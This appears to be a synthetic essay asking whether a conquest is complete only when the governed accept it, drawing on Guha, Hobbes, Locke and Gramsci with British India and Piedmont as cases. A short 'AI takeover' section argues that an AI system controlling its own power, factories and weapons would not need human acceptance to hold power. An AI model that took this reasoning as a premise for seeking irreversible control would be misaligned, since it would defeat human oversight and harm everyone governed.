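# Dominance without hegemony: is a conquest or takeover complete before the governed accept it?

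## What it means for a conquest to be complete

Dominance without hegemony is the historian Ranajit Guha's term for rule that relies more on force than on persuasion, and he applied it to British India. The term bears on a much older argument about when a conquest is complete. Some writers hold that defeating an army and seizing a treasury only begins a conquest, which is complete when the people of the country accept the conqueror. Others think it is complete once the conqueror can collect taxes and put down revolts.

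India is a difficult case for both camps. The East India Company, a London trading corporation with its own army, took over the revenues of Bengal in August 1765, and British rule in the subcontinent lasted until 1947. Yet Guha (1997), in *Dominance without Hegemony*, argued that the colonial state never became hegemonic. In his account, persuasion outweighed coercion in Britain but coercion outweighed persuasion in India, so the foremost democracy of the West was running an autocracy in the East. If he is right, and if a conquest needs the acceptance of the conquered, the British did not complete theirs in 182 years of rule. That seems odd. Perhaps acceptance isn't needed, or perhaps the British had more of it than Guha allowed, but it is hard to choose between these explanations before settling what "complete" means.

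### British India in outline

The Company first became a ruler in Bengal, in the north-east. In 1757 its troops under Robert Clive beat the Nawab, the ruler of the province, at Plassey. UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* recounts that Mir Jafar, who wanted the Nawab's throne, had sided with Clive, and that most of the Nawab's soldiers had taken bribes to surrender or change sides. After the Company won again at Buxar in 1764, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted it the *diwani* (the right to collect revenue) of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in 1765. Over the following decades the Company extended its territory by war and treaty. In 1857 Indian soldiers in its army mutinied at Meerut, and revolt spread across much of northern India. The British suppressed it, and in 1858 the Crown took over government from the Company. Between 1919 and 1922 huge numbers of Indians joined protests against the Rowlatt Act,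 which allowed detention without trial, and then Mohandas Gandhi's campaign of non-cooperation. The Quit India movement of 1942 demanded that the British leave at once, and the government jailed its leaders and suppressed it by force. Britain withdrew in 1947, and two states, India and Pakistan, replaced its rule.

### Completion tests

A completion test is a condition that must hold before a conquest or takeover counts as finished. Possible tests are that the enemy has no army left in the field, that the conqueror collects the taxes, or that the conquered regard the conqueror as their rightful government. Writers seldom say which test they are using, so two historians can agree about every event and still disagree by centuries about when a conquest ended.

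Historians can agree on the facts of the Spanish conquest of the Americas and still date its completion very differently, depending on the standard they use. If capturing the enemy's capital is enough, Hernán Cortés completed the conquest of the Aztec empire in 1521. If no independent native city may remain, the conquest of the Maya was not complete until Tayasal fell in 1697. If Spanish control had to reach everyone the Crown claimed as a subject, the conquest may never have been complete, since rebellions kept breaking out and some peoples lived beyond Spanish rule for centuries. Accounts of Company rule in India differ in a similar way, though by fewer years. They start it in 1757, 1765 or 1773, depending on whether the writer cares most about the battle, the revenue or the arrival of a governor-general.

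None of this makes the choice of test arbitrary. A useful test picks out something that makes a difference to what happens next. People who propose acceptance as the test usually have a prediction in mind, namely that rule without it will be costly or brittle, and one can check a prediction in a way that one cannot check a bare definition. (Completeness is also a different thing from permanence. A conquest might be complete in 1800 and undone in 1900, much as a finished house can burn down.)

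### Why a villager pays his tax

Acceptance is the general word for the governed going along with their rulers for any reason, and it covers attitudes that have little in common. A villager who pays a tax to his new rulers every year may have any of several motives. (In Bengal he would more likely have paid a landholder, who then paid the Company, but this doesn't affect the example.) He might pay from fear, because the collector's men beat a neighbour who refused last year. He might pay from habit, because his father paid the previous ruler at the same season and he has never given it much thought. He might pay for advantage, because the new rulers keep bandits off the road to market and he reckons the tax costs him less than the bandits would. Or he might simply think he owes the tax, as he would owe a debt.

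In all these cases the villager acquiesces, and the collector's ledger has the same entry. Acquiescence is compliance without organised resistance, whatever people believe, so a villager who curses the collector afterwards or hides part of the crop has still acquiesced.

Consent is narrower than acquiescence. People consent when they obey because they think the rule is right or in their interest, and not only because they are afraid. A villager who pays a tax because he thinks he owes it consents, as does one who pays because he wants the road kept safe, but one who pays only out of fear does not. Habit is harder to classify. A man who pays without thinking about it has been neither intimidated nor won over, so under this definition he acquiesces without consenting. This may matter a good deal, because habit probably accounts for much of the obedience that any settled government receives.

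In the sense that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, submission is an express or implied promise to obey, given in return for life and liberty, whatever the motive. A villager who, to save his life, swears to pay the soldiers who have arrived has submitted, although fear was his only reason. His neighbour, whom the soldiers keep in chains and who has promised nothing, has not submitted, even if they take the same sum from him. The difference mattered a great deal to Hobbes, though it may not matter to whoever collects the money.

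In Guha's usage, hegemony describes a whole system of rule in which persuasion outweighs coercion, so examining a single villager could not reveal it. Because hegemony is a matter of proportion, a hegemonic state still has police and prisons, and a state with or without hegemony will have some taxpayers who pay from fear and others who think they owe the tax. Guha's claim about India therefore allows that some Indians consented to British rule, and a list of loyal princes and contented clerks would not refute it. The claim is also hard to check, since there is no agreed scale for weighing persuasion against coercion.

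The reasons people pay a tax matter even when the money comes in regardless, because they lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If the collector arrives without his armed escort, the villager who paid out of fear stops paying, while the one who paid out of habit probably carries on for a while. The villager who pays in return for a safe road will reconsider if a rival offers the same road for less. The one who believes he owes the tax may go on paying at a loss and teach his sons to do the same. Real people mix these motives, and people living under armed rule have good reason to misreport them, so the motives are much harder to tell apart in archival records than in theory.

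The British tried to make their taxes look rightfully owed. Guha, in *Dominación sin hegemonía*, the Spanish edition of the same book, describes how early colonial histories drew on medieval chronicles to place British rule in a line of conquests that began with the Turko-Afghans. The tradition they invoked let conquerors take tribute from the conquered, so the new tax collector could pass for the latest holder of an old office. The book opens with the remark that there is one Indian battle Britain never won. Guha means the battle over who would own India's past, which is connected to whether Indians consented to British rule but distinct from it, since a people may reject the conqueror's version of their history and still pay his taxes.

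### Holding a country and having a right to it

Whether a conqueror's rule holds is a factual question about whether people obey its orders, whether the revenue arrives, and whether anyone can dislodge it. Legitimacy is a separate, moral question, and a person can flatly deny that the rule is legitimate while granting that it has held for a century. In the sense that matters for the puzzle about India, whether a conquest is complete is a factual question.

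People run the two together partly because "legitimacy" has a factual sense as well. That most villagers believe the tax due is a fact about villagers, open to evidence like any other. That the tax *is* due is a moral claim, and their believing it doesn't make it so. Consent bears on completeness only as a fact of the former sort, a state of mind that may or may not keep a government going. (There is also a long tradition of arguing that consent is what makes a government rightful. That is a separate argument, and one can reject it without learning anything about whether the British were secure in Bengal.)

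The grant of 1765 illustrates the difference. The emperor was among the losers at Buxar. According to the article *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*, he sent the victorious British commander a robe of honour that he had worn himself, and his decree of 12 August 1765 granted the diwani to the Company as a "free gift", which Clive received at an imperial court in Allahabad. Formally, the Company held the revenues of Bengal through its sovereign's generosity. But the Company's own men remained troubled by the question of who was king of Bengal. Guha reports that Warren Hastings, its first governor-general, and Philip Francis, his great opponent on the governing council, both said the Company's kingship derived entirely from the right of conquest. Guha agrees that the Company's power came from conquest, though hardly that conquest gave it a right to rule. On his account, everything the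 Company did as revenue collector depended on armed force.

Whether the East India Company held its title by gift or by right of conquest does not settle whether it could collect the revenue. It could, and Cast in Stone's *1765, The Grant of Diwani* notes that it used the money to finance its trade and military operations. The same entry lists the consequences for the people of Bengal as misgovernment, exploitation and eventually a humanitarian disaster. That record weighs heavily against the Company morally, but it has much less bearing on whether the conquest was complete, unless someone can show that misery on that scale made the Company's rule harder to maintain.

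### Gramsci, Guha and Subaltern Studies

Guha took the word hegemony from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), a leader of the Communist Party of Italy who developed the idea in notebooks he began in 1929 while imprisoned by Mussolini's regime. Gramsci used it for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* describes as a process of "intellectual and moral leadership" that embeds a ruling class across society. He wanted to know what revolution would require in states, such as Italy, that had already won some degree of popular consent. He was therefore writing mainly about the rule of one class over others within a country, and applying the idea to a foreign conqueror extends it. Maddox's short review of Guha's book, *Dominance without Hegemony by Ranajit Guha (1997)*, presents Guha and his colleagues as applying Gramsci's pairing of dominance and hegemony to India partly to expose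 its difficulties there.

Guha (1923–2023) came from a landowning family in an east Bengal village. Tenants who visited the house touched the feet of the master and his sons, and never sat down. Guha was active in the Communist Party of India in the 1940s but drew away from party politics after the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. He moved to Britain in 1959 and taught at the University of Sussex and later at the Australian National University. His first book, published in 1963, was about the Permanent Settlement, which fixed Bengal's land revenue in 1793. He had been thinking about Bengal's revenue system and the theory behind it for more than twenty years before he wrote about hegemony.

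The Subaltern Studies group formed around Guha and published its first volume in 1982. It took the word "subaltern" from Gramsci, and Guha (1982), in *Subaltern Studies I*, used the dictionary meaning, "of inferior rank", whether by class, caste, age, gender, office or anything else. The six scholars who planned the volume objected to histories in which officials and nationalist leaders made Indian politics and everyone else followed. In his opening statement, Guha cited the 1919 upsurge against the Rowlatt Act and the Quit India movement of 1942 as cases where ordinary people defied elite control or acted without it. He also wrote that the hegemony of the Indian bourgeoisie, the propertied class whose failure to speak for the nation was his theme in 1982, had never reached vast areas of popular life and consciousness. Only the British state's failure to achieve hegemony bears directly on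 whether a conquest was complete, and Guha developed that case in essays he wrote in 1986 and 1987 and later revised for the book.

### AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over human affairs, and humans would no longer be able to reverse it. This could happen through a sudden seizure of power or a slow transfer of decisions to machines. Under this definition, a takeover is complete when it is irreversible, whether or not humans accept it. Most conquests have not met that test. British rule in India, for example, ended in 1947.

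Whether a complete conquest should require acceptance depends on whether conquerors need the people they conquer, and students of conquest have mostly been able to assume that they do. The East India Company won Plassey with the help of the Nawab's own men, paid for its wars out of Indian taxes, and fought them largely with Indian recruits. It could withstand one villager refusing to pay, but millions refusing at once would have ruined it. This dependence, a ruler's need for the labour, taxes, soldiers or officials that the ruled supply, explains why even a ruler with no interest in anyone's good opinion has had to worry about whether people would comply. Settlers who wanted land but had no use for its inhabitants were an exception. They could do without the inhabitants' acceptance, and often drove them out or killed them.

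If an AI system ran its own power stations, factories and weapons, it would have no use for a villager's tax, and it is hard to see how his refusal to pay would harm it. This case is hypothetical, since AI systems today depend on people for their chips, electricity and repairs. A future system might go on needing human cooperation for a long time, or want it for other reasons. But if the dependence did end, the usual argument that conquerors must win some kind of acceptance would lose its main premise, which is that they need the people they govern.

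## Hobbes and Gramsci: acceptance is what settles a conquest

Conquerors have usually needed the labour and taxes of the people they conquered, so they have had practical reasons to care whether those people would comply. Thomas Hobbes and Antonio Gramsci gave acceptance a larger role. Hobbes held that a victory becomes a conquest only when the losers promise to obey, even if they promise out of terror. Gramsci wrote mostly about one class ruling another, but if his account of power is right, a conqueror who has won only obedience still has most of his work to do, because the ruled must also accept his leadership.

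### Overcome and conquered

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the winning side in the English civil wars executed Charles I. In 1650 the new government had required adult men to promise to be faithful to it, and those who had sworn loyalty to the king had to decide whether they could honestly make that promise. In the book's closing section, *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes complained that people had not learned from the wars when a subject becomes obliged to a conqueror, or even what conquest is.

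Hobbes distinguishes overcoming a man from conquering him. A victor who kills a man has overcome him but not conquered him. The same is true if the victor puts him in prison or in chains, because he is still an enemy and may save himself if he can. The victor conquers him only when the man promises obedience and is allowed life and liberty in return. Hobbes therefore defines conquest as acquiring the right of sovereignty by victory, and he holds that the victor acquires this right when the people submit, which may be well after the battle.

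In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes distinguishes a captive from a servant. A captive in chains is almost entirely in his master's power, but he works to avoid the cruelty of his taskmasters and owes them nothing. He may break his bonds and even kill his master without injustice. A servant has promised not to run away or do violence, so his master trusts him with the freedom of his body. Chains are therefore for a man whose obedience the master does not yet have. Surrender alone does not make a man a servant. A soldier who throws down his weapons and asks for quarter has only put off his death until the victor decides what to do with him, and his life is secure when the victor trusts him with his liberty.

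A promise to obey matters practically as well as legally. A conqueror who has to keep every inhabitant of a province under guard cannot use those guards for anything else. If the inhabitants have promised to obey, and he trusts the promise enough to send most of the guards away, he can collect taxes with a few clerks and march the army elsewhere. That change is large and visible, and it is reasonable to say that it completes the conquest.

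The promise need not be spoken. Hobbes says a man who was never asked for one, perhaps because he wasn't important enough, submits by living openly under the conqueror's protection. If he lives there secretly, he has not submitted, and the conqueror may treat him as a spy. If he was abroad when his country fell, he is not conquered until he comes home and submits. For Hobbes, conquest therefore happens person by person, although he also applies the idea to whole countries, noting that the Romans called a province "pacified" once its people had promised to do what Rome commanded.

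Hobbes also specifies when a person may submit. An ordinary subject is free to do so once the enemy's guards and garrisons control his means of living, since his old sovereign can no longer protect him. A soldier has taken on an extra obligation, and must hold out for as long as his own side has an army in the field and feeds him. To those who worried that submitting meant helping the enemy, Hobbes replied that refusing helps the enemy more, because the enemy takes everything from those who refuse but only part of the estates of those who submit.

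### Why a frightened promise counts

Hobbes argues that a promise to obey is binding even when a conqueror extracts it by force, because fear lies behind every government. People who set up a sovereign by agreement do it because they fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do it because they fear him. If fear cancelled promises, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey. He grants that some promises made under threat inside an established state don't bind, but he says this is because the law forbids the thing promised, so the person promising had no right to give it, and not because of the fear.

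This reply is stronger than it looks, but it doesn't account for a difference between paying a watchman out of fear of burglars and paying the burglar. Hobbes would presumably answer that people in both positions want to stay alive and have found a way to do so.

For the factual question, however, it matters whether people who promised out of fear keep their promises, and it hardly matters whether fear cancels the *obligation*. In Part II of *Leviathan*, in the chapter on the liberty of subjects, Hobbes describes the civil laws, which people fasten on themselves by covenant, as bonds that are weak in their own nature and hold because breaking them is dangerous. The promise probably adds terms to that danger. A captive in chains gains little by behaving well, whereas a man who has exchanged obedience for his life and liberty has something to lose for as long as the conqueror keeps to the bargain.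 A conqueror who slaughters people after they have submitted gives everyone else a reason to fight on. Hobbes ends by saying that he wrote the whole book to show "the mutual relation between protection and obedience", and his test works best as a claim about that exchange.

He was firm that conquerors should not ask for more. Among the things most likely to kill a state he listed the demand that subjects approve of everything their conquerors did in the past, on top of obeying them in future. Scarcely any commonwealth in the world, he thought, had beginnings that anyone could justify in conscience. If the right of England's kings depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, there might be no tie of obedience left anywhere. Worse, a ruler who rests his title on the justice of his war hands the same argument to the next successful rebel. So the conquered may think that the invasion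 was a crime and still count as fully conquered. (They had better think it quietly. Hobbes also held that a state which tolerates open hatred of tyranny is tolerating hatred of the state.)

Tacit submission is the weak point in this argument. If living openly under a garrison's protection counts as a promise, nearly everyone submits as soon as the fighting moves on, including the farmer who went back to his field because he had nowhere else to go. Submission of this kind is very hard to distinguish from acquiescence. The test still excludes guerrillas in the hills, people in prison camps, and towns that an army has surrounded but not entered. But once the fighting has stopped, almost every conquest will pass, so the test is little help in predicting which ones will last.

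### Locke's robber

John Locke took up the forced promise about forty years later, in chapter 16 of his *Second Treatise of Government*. He argues that a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger-point to sign over his estate gets no title to it. An unjust conqueror gets no better title, because his rank and the number of his followers don't make the theft lawful. Locke reasons that someone who takes a horse by force must return it at once, and that someone who forces a promise must likewise release the person who made it. That person is no more bound by having spoken the words than a thief gains a right to a purse because the victim handed it over at gunpoint.

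Locke says that conquest is as far from setting up a government as demolishing a house is from building a new one in its place. Even in a just war, the conqueror gains power only over the lives of those who fought or helped in the unjust war against him, and a claim on their goods to cover his losses. The others in the country have forfeited nothing, and neither have the children of the defeated men, who are born free. His power over the defeated men ends when they die, and their descendants keep the right to shake off his rule until they have a government they willingly consent to.

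Locke and Hobbes disagree about whether the conquered owe obedience, but much less about what happens. Locke accepts that a conqueror usually compels people to submit to whatever government he chooses to impose, and then writes that "the enquiry is, what right he has to do so?" Locke may well have the better answer to this moral question, but Hobbes is more useful for the factual one, even though he too was writing about right and obligation. Hobbes picked out the event when the defeated stop being enemies under guard and start living openly under the new power, which an observer can look for without deciding what anybody owes.

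Locke thought that the Greek Christians might justly cast off Turkish rule whenever they could. By then the Ottomans had ruled most Greeks for more than two centuries, and Locke didn't suggest that lacking the right made their rule any less real. But his argument can have practical effects if the conquered believe it. People who regard their submission as void will withdraw it when they safely can, and their children may grow up thinking the same. The Greeks rose in 1821, some 130 years after Locke wrote. A conquest can pass Hobbes's test for generations and still leave this grievance behind.

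Locke also remarks in passing that conquerors and conquered seldom fail to merge into one people under the same laws. This suggests a different test, by which a conquest is complete when people can no longer say who the conquerors were. The Normans in England eventually met this test, but the British in India never came close.

### Political society and civil society

Hobbes can explain why beaten people obey the army that beat them, but he has less to say about why people support a government for decades when the army is out of sight and the government does little for them. That puzzled Gramsci. Pass (2019), in *A (Liberal) Sheep in (Marxist) Wolf’s Clothing*, describes his question as why working classes would keep supporting a political system, sometimes a fascist one, that clashed so clearly with their interests.

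Gramsci's answer starts with a broader definition of the state. People ordinarily use the word for the government, the courts, the police and the army, which rule by command and which Gramsci called political society. He added civil society, the bodies that people think of as private, such as churches, newspapers, clubs and associations, through which a ruling group gets others to adopt its view of the world as plain good sense. He called the two together the integral state, and Pass quotes his description of it as everything by which a ruling class justifies and maintains its dominance and also "manages to win the active consent of those over whom it rules". In another note Gramsci summarized this as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion".

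Active consent is a demanding standard, and the farmer who quietly obeys and pays does not meet it. Gramsci thought that rulers needed more than persuasion to win it, and that hegemony had its basis in the leading group's decisive role in the economy. His example was the Moderates, the liberal monarchists who prevailed in the Risorgimento (the nineteenth-century unification of Italy). *Selections from Prison Notebooks* (Gramsci, 2020), an English edition of his notes from the 1930s, describes how they won over the country's intellectuals. Vincenzo Gioberti, a philosopher on their side, gave educated Italians a national philosophy they could be proud of, while the rival democrats around Giuseppe Mazzini offered only vague statements. The Moderates also had a programme for the schools, which gave teachers an activity of their own. Their scholars' congresses drew in the professors, whom the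 lesser intellectuals tended to follow. After 1848–49 the Kingdom of Piedmont took in exiled intellectuals from the rest of Italy. The Moderates also used church property to create a new layer of landowners whose fortunes depended on the new political order. All of these people had reasons to want the Moderates to succeed, including jobs and land.

### Russia, the West and trench warfare

Gramsci also used this enlarged concept of the state to explain why revolution succeeded in Russia and failed further west. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 by seizing the state. Communists elsewhere made similar attempts and lost; Pass mentions the German party's attempt of March 1921, which the state crushed. Gramsci thought that in Russia the state had been nearly everything and civil society had hardly developed, so little remained that could resist the revolutionaries once the state fell. In the West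 the state was only "an outer ditch", with the fortresses and earthworks of civil society behind it.

Gramsci drew his comparison between war and politics from the First World War, in a passage that Perry Anderson, a British Marxist historian, quotes at length in his 1976 essay for New Left Review. In a war of manoeuvre, an army breaks through and wins by speed. The Russians tried this against Austria and in East Prussia, with brilliant but brief success. In a war of position, the armies are dug in, and behind the visible trenches is the whole industrial and organisational system that replaces men and guns after each loss. A heavy bombardment may seem to have destroyed the enemy's defences when it has damaged only their outer surface, so the attackers advance into a line that still works. Gramsci thought economic crises in advanced countries were like the bombardment, because a slump does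 not by itself organise the attackers or make the defenders lose faith in their own strength. A party that wants power in such a country therefore has to fight a long war of position through its institutions, in which sudden assaults play a minor, tactical part.

Gramsci had revolutionaries in mind here, but an invader can be in a similar position. Suppose he has taken the capital, the treasury and the barracks. In a country like Russia as Gramsci described it, there may be little else to take. In a country with a dense civil society, the clergy, teachers, merchants and lawyers are still active, and any of them may organise against him. If they work for him instead, he has support that will last through a bad year. The amount of acceptance a conqueror needs would then vary between countries. This is a more modest claim than saying every conquest needs acceptance, and arguably a more believable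 one.

Gramsci wrote that an army can't choose which form of war to fight unless it has a crushing superiority over the enemy from the start. He did not say what the political counterpart of such superiority would be. If there is one, a ruler who had it might never need to fight for the schools and newspapers.

Rulers can also lose hegemony after winning it. Around 1930 Gramsci wrote of a crisis of authority, in which the ruling class has lost its consensus and is no longer leading but only dominant, relying on force because large numbers of people have stopped believing what they used to believe. He thought this could happen when the rulers failed in some great undertaking for which they had demanded popular support, such as a war, or when formerly passive people suddenly entered politics. He described the crisis as a time when the old is dying and the new cannot be born. Gramsci therefore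 treats being "only dominant" as a disorder, but one that rulers can survive for years, as the fascist government that imprisoned him did.

The diagnosis may not apply to a foreign conqueror. A class in a crisis of authority has disappointed people who once believed in it. A conqueror who never had hegemony had no such belief to lose, and he may have built his army and police from the start on the assumption that the population dislikes him. His position could be steadier than that of the class, unless passive people become active, since he would then have no old loyalty to draw on.

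### Piedmont

Of Gramsci's cases, the making of the Italian state is the closest to a conquest. Before 1859 the peninsula was divided into kingdoms and duchies, and Austria held much of the north. By 1861 the Kingdom of Piedmont had brought most of the peninsula under its own king. Chris Bambery, in an introduction to Gramsci's thought, attributes this largely to Piedmont's diplomatic and military manoeuvres, with some popular involvement. He says that the Piedmontese state effectively absorbed the peninsula and that the new state had no mass base.

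In a 1933 note on Piedmont, Gramsci says that groups all over Italy might have united to form a national ruling class. But they wanted their interests to dominate and did not want to "lead" anybody, by which he meant bringing their own interests into line with those of other groups. They looked to a new force, free of every compromise and condition, to be the arbiter of the nation. Piedmont was that force, and it did what a political party would have done for them, with the advantage of already having an army and a diplomatic service. Gramsci calls this one of the cases of "dictatorship without hegemony".

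The phrase "without hegemony" applies here to the local groups, which dominated without leading. Piedmont did lead those groups. Gramsci says that in such a case one part of a social group exercises hegemony over the whole group, but the group does not exercise it over anyone else. Landowners and liberals in Tuscany or Naples followed Piedmont fairly willingly, while the peasants, who were most of the population, were ruled by dictatorship.

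This was clearest in Sicily. When Giuseppe Garibaldi's volunteers landed there in 1860, peasants rose against the barons, hoping for land. Gramsci writes that Garibaldi's side crushed these risings pitilessly and created a National Guard to use against the peasants. He adds that Nino Bixio, one of Garibaldi's commanders, led a repressive expedition into the region around Catania, where the risings were most violent. Officials called the disorder around Naples and in Sicily until 1870 "brigandage". Gramsci thought that in this period the word almost always meant peasants trying to get land.

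His general name for a change of this kind is passive revolution. He took the phrase from Vincenzo Cuoco, who had used it of the Neapolitan revolution of 1799, and altered its meaning a good deal. In a passive revolution, a state makes the changes that a popular movement made in revolutionary France, and the mass of people have little part in it. (Gramsci also called Gandhism a naïve theory of passive revolution with religious overtones, which few of Gandhi's followers would have accepted.)

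If hegemony is the test of completion, Piedmont had not completed its acquisition of Italy in 1861, or even in 1870, when the brigandage died down. Yet the kingdom stood until Italians voted for a republic in 1946, which seems to count against the thick test. Two of Gramsci's arguments bear on this problem. The first is that the state's narrow base harmed it later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Lyons Theses, which he wrote with Palmiro Togliatti for the Communist Party's congress in January 1926, argued that the unified state lacked a substantial popular base and that fascism was preserving the rule of northern industrialists and southern landowners by armed force. This may be right, but it is hard to attribute a weakness that appeared some sixty years later to the events of 1861, particularly with a world war and a post-war slump in between.

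Gramsci's other point seems more useful. In a letter from prison, he described how the ruling group had absorbed the leaders of one opposition movement after another. Between 1860 and 1876, the monarchy took in nearly all of the Action Party, the party of Mazzini and Garibaldi. A government that keeps recruiting the people who would otherwise lead a revolt can govern for a long time without their followers' consent.

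Gramsci also compared Piedmont with Serbia, which had cast itself as the Piedmont of the Balkans and dominated the new Yugoslavia after 1918. He thought Serbia did not succeed as Piedmont had because the war had awakened the peasants politically, which had not happened in Italy after 1848. He wondered what would have followed if the brigandage of the 1860s had broken out in Yugoslavia after 1919, when the peasants had far more social weight and political experience. Two cases can't establish much, and Yugoslavia differed from Italy in other ways, most obviously in its rival nationalities. But the comparison shows that Gramsci thought dominance without hegemony could work while most of the governed were politically inexperienced, and would work much less well afterwards.

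### Anderson's charge and Thomas's reading

A completion test based on hegemony is only as clear as the idea of hegemony, and Anderson argued in his essay that the idea was not very clear. He sympathized with Gramsci, who had to express new thoughts in vocabulary borrowed from Machiavelli and the philosopher Benedetto Croce, and had to get them past a fascist censor. Anderson called the result "a work censored twice over". He also had a political reason for going back to the texts, because in 1976 the large communist parties of Italy, France and Spain claimed Gramsci as an ancestor and seemed close to entering government by election.

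According to Pass's summary, Anderson found three incompatible accounts of where power lies: civil society outweighs the state, the two are in balance, or the state includes both. Anderson thought that Gramsci mostly kept the two apart, with coercion belonging to the state and consent to civil society. If that is so, and if civil society is the stronger, it seems to follow that a party could win the culture first and then take office peacefully, without confronting the army. Anderson conceded that Gramsci probably intended no such thing. Wolfgang Streeck, reviewing Anderson's later book on the subject, *The H-Word*, for the London Review of Books, explains that Anderson worried too much attention to consent could lead people to underrate the force that the state would ultimately use.

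The charge matters for conquest because a conqueror would have to do different things under each account. If consent is located in civil society and decides the outcome, then schools, churches and newspapers determine whether the conquest is complete, and the strength of the garrison is secondary. If the state includes both coercion and consent, completeness depends on the garrison and the schools together.

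Pass agrees that hegemony without coercion is a bad theory, but denies that it was Gramsci's. He blames readers who treat the word as a synonym for leadership based on consent. *Perry Anderson's Long Goodbye*, a review of Anderson's books in The Nation, glosses hegemonic leadership as "a leadership by consent", for example, though it adds that such leadership always involves some concession to those who are led. Pass considers the consent-only reading essentially liberal, and an odd view to find in a communist who died unrepentant after years in Mussolini's prisons. Gramsci's writings give Pass good support. Gramsci described hegemony as a complement to the theory of the state as force, so he was not replacing that theory. He borrowed Machiavelli's image of the centaur, half beast and half man, for the union of force and consent. He also criticised other thinkers for treating the state and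 civil society as really separate, when the separation was only a method of analysis.

This last point is the basis of the best reply to Anderson, which Pass takes from the philosopher Peter Thomas. On Thomas's reading, Gramsci was not inconsistent about where hegemony is located, because it has no single location. Hegemony is something a class does in both civil society and the state. A class builds support through associations, schools and the press, turns that support into political power, and then uses that power, including force, to strengthen its position in those institutions. Workers' Liberty (2019), reviewing Thomas's book *The Gramscian Moment*, quotes him as saying that a class's ability to secure the consent of its allies also relies on its ability to coordinate domination over their opponents. He adds that leadership in civil society will collapse if nobody tries to turn it into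 political power.

In Piedmont's case, a Sicilian landowner could support the new kingdom with some enthusiasm because it would send troops when his tenants rebelled. Without those troops, his consent might not have lasted long. So a conqueror can't win by force first and then win people over as a separate task, because his supporters will want to know that he can still protect them from his enemies.

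Thomas's reading probably does answer the most serious part of the charge against Gramsci. Thomas treats the passages that separate state and civil society as analytical shorthand, and gives priority to those that join them. Other readers could weigh the passages differently, since Gramsci never had the chance to revise his notes into a single argument. The reading also makes "dictatorship without hegemony" harder to recognise, because if force is a normal part of hegemony, we can't tell from the presence of force in a country whether its rulers have hegemony. We need some rule for judging the mixture of coercion and persuasion, and Guha would later supply one by asking which was the greater part.

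### What each test requires

Under Hobbes's test, a conquest of a province is complete when the old sovereign can no longer protect the people there, when they are at liberty rather than under guard, and when they have promised to obey or are living openly under the new power. A historian could apply the test district by district, noting where a rival army still feeds its soldiers or the inhabitants are in hiding. The inhabitants' opinion of the conqueror, or of how he came to be there, doesn't affect the result. In the country around Naples, where brigandage went on through the 1860s, the conquest would count as complete in about 1870.

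A test drawn from Gramsci is much harder to pass. The conqueror has to lead groups outside his own camp, which means giving up some of what he wants so that they get some of what they want. Schools, churches and newspapers have to spread his view of things, or at least one in which his rule looks natural. He may keep his army, and on Thomas's reading he should. But he should be able to lose a war or go through a slump without having to rely on force alone, so it may take a crisis to show whether the conquest was complete. Because hegemony can be lost, a conquest that passes the test in one generation could fail it in the next. By this standard the peasants around Naples were still unconquered in 1870, and Gramsci, writing in prison sixty years later, did not think Italy's rulers had won them over yet.

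## Guha: British rule in India was dominance without hegemony

Guha set out a general account of power before he applied it to India. His rule that hegemony exists where persuasion outweighs coercion comes from that account.

### Dominance and subordination

According to Guha, every relation of power has two sides, dominance (D) and subordination (S). Each logically implies the other, because nobody can dominate unless somebody else is subordinate. He writes the relation as D/S and expects to find it wherever one person has power over another, whether a viceroy over a province or a husband over his wife. D/S alone therefore doesn't distinguish one country from another.

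The differences come from the elements of dominance (D) and subordination (S). Dominance consists of coercion (C) and persuasion (P), and subordination consists of collaboration (C*) and resistance (R). Collaboration means any work, service or obedience by the ruled that keeps the rulers in power. A clerk who copies letters for the government collaborates, and so does a peasant who pays his rent, whatever either of them thinks of the British. Although dominance and subordination logically imply each other, their elements don't. Coercion usually comes with some persuasion, and collaboration with some resistance, but the amount of each depends on history.

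Guha calls these proportions the "organic composition" of power. He borrowed the phrase from Marxist economics, where the organic composition of capital compares what a business spends on machinery and materials with what it spends on labour. Two businesses of the same size can grow at different rates if their ratios differ. Likewise, life under two governments that both use police and schools can be very different if one relies mainly on police and the other on schools.

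Guha therefore defines hegemony as a kind of dominance, one in which persuasion outweighs coercion. Gramsci had often contrasted the two, with a class leading its allies and dominating its enemies. Guha thought this contrast had given liberal readers a pretext for imagining a state that coerces nobody, although Gramsci's own work suggested otherwise. Guha's definition rules out such a state, because without coercion there would be no dominance, and therefore no hegemony. He also held that no rule by force is free of dissent. He wrote that even a Nazi fantasy of total force includes nightmares about dissenters, and even a populist dream of total consent includes policemen.

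This definition of hegemony compares the ruler's persuasion with the ruler's coercion, not the subjects' collaboration with their resistance. A government may still lack hegemony where nearly everyone collaborates and hardly anyone rebels, if fear is the main reason. So a historian can't tell whether a government had hegemony by counting revolts, and Guha's claim about India doesn't require that Indians were always about to rebel.

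### Weighing without a scale

Guha says that an inventory of coercive and persuasive acts would be useless for weighing one against the other, because politics has no clear boundary and its elements keep affecting one another. Something that begins as coercion may end as persuasion, and collaboration may turn into resistance. If recruiters force a young man into the army, and he comes home ten years later with a pension and tells his neighbours to stay loyal, it isn't obvious whether to count his service as coercion or persuasion.

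So the definition is an inequality, P > C, with no unit for measuring either side. One could try to supply a test, perhaps by asking whether the government could more easily do without its police or its schools for a year. Guha doesn't propose one. He makes an overall judgement based on the laws and institutions of British India, what its rulers feared, and what thoughtful Indians said about living under it. Such judgements can be sound in extreme cases, since we can see without measuring anything that guards run a prison by force. But India was a less extreme case, and some of the best evidence of persuasion there comes from Guha's own work.

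### British idioms and Indian ones

Guha looks at the traditions that people drew on when they gave orders, did favours, served or protested. He finds two idioms in each, one from British political culture and the other from Indian traditions older than the conquest.

| Element | British idiom | Indian idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Order | *Danda*: punishment, and the authority to inflict it |
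| Persuasion | Improvement | *Dharma*: moral duty according to one's place in society |
| Collaboration | Obedience | *Bhakti*: devotion |
| Resistance | Rightful dissent | Dharmic protest: correcting a breach of dharma |

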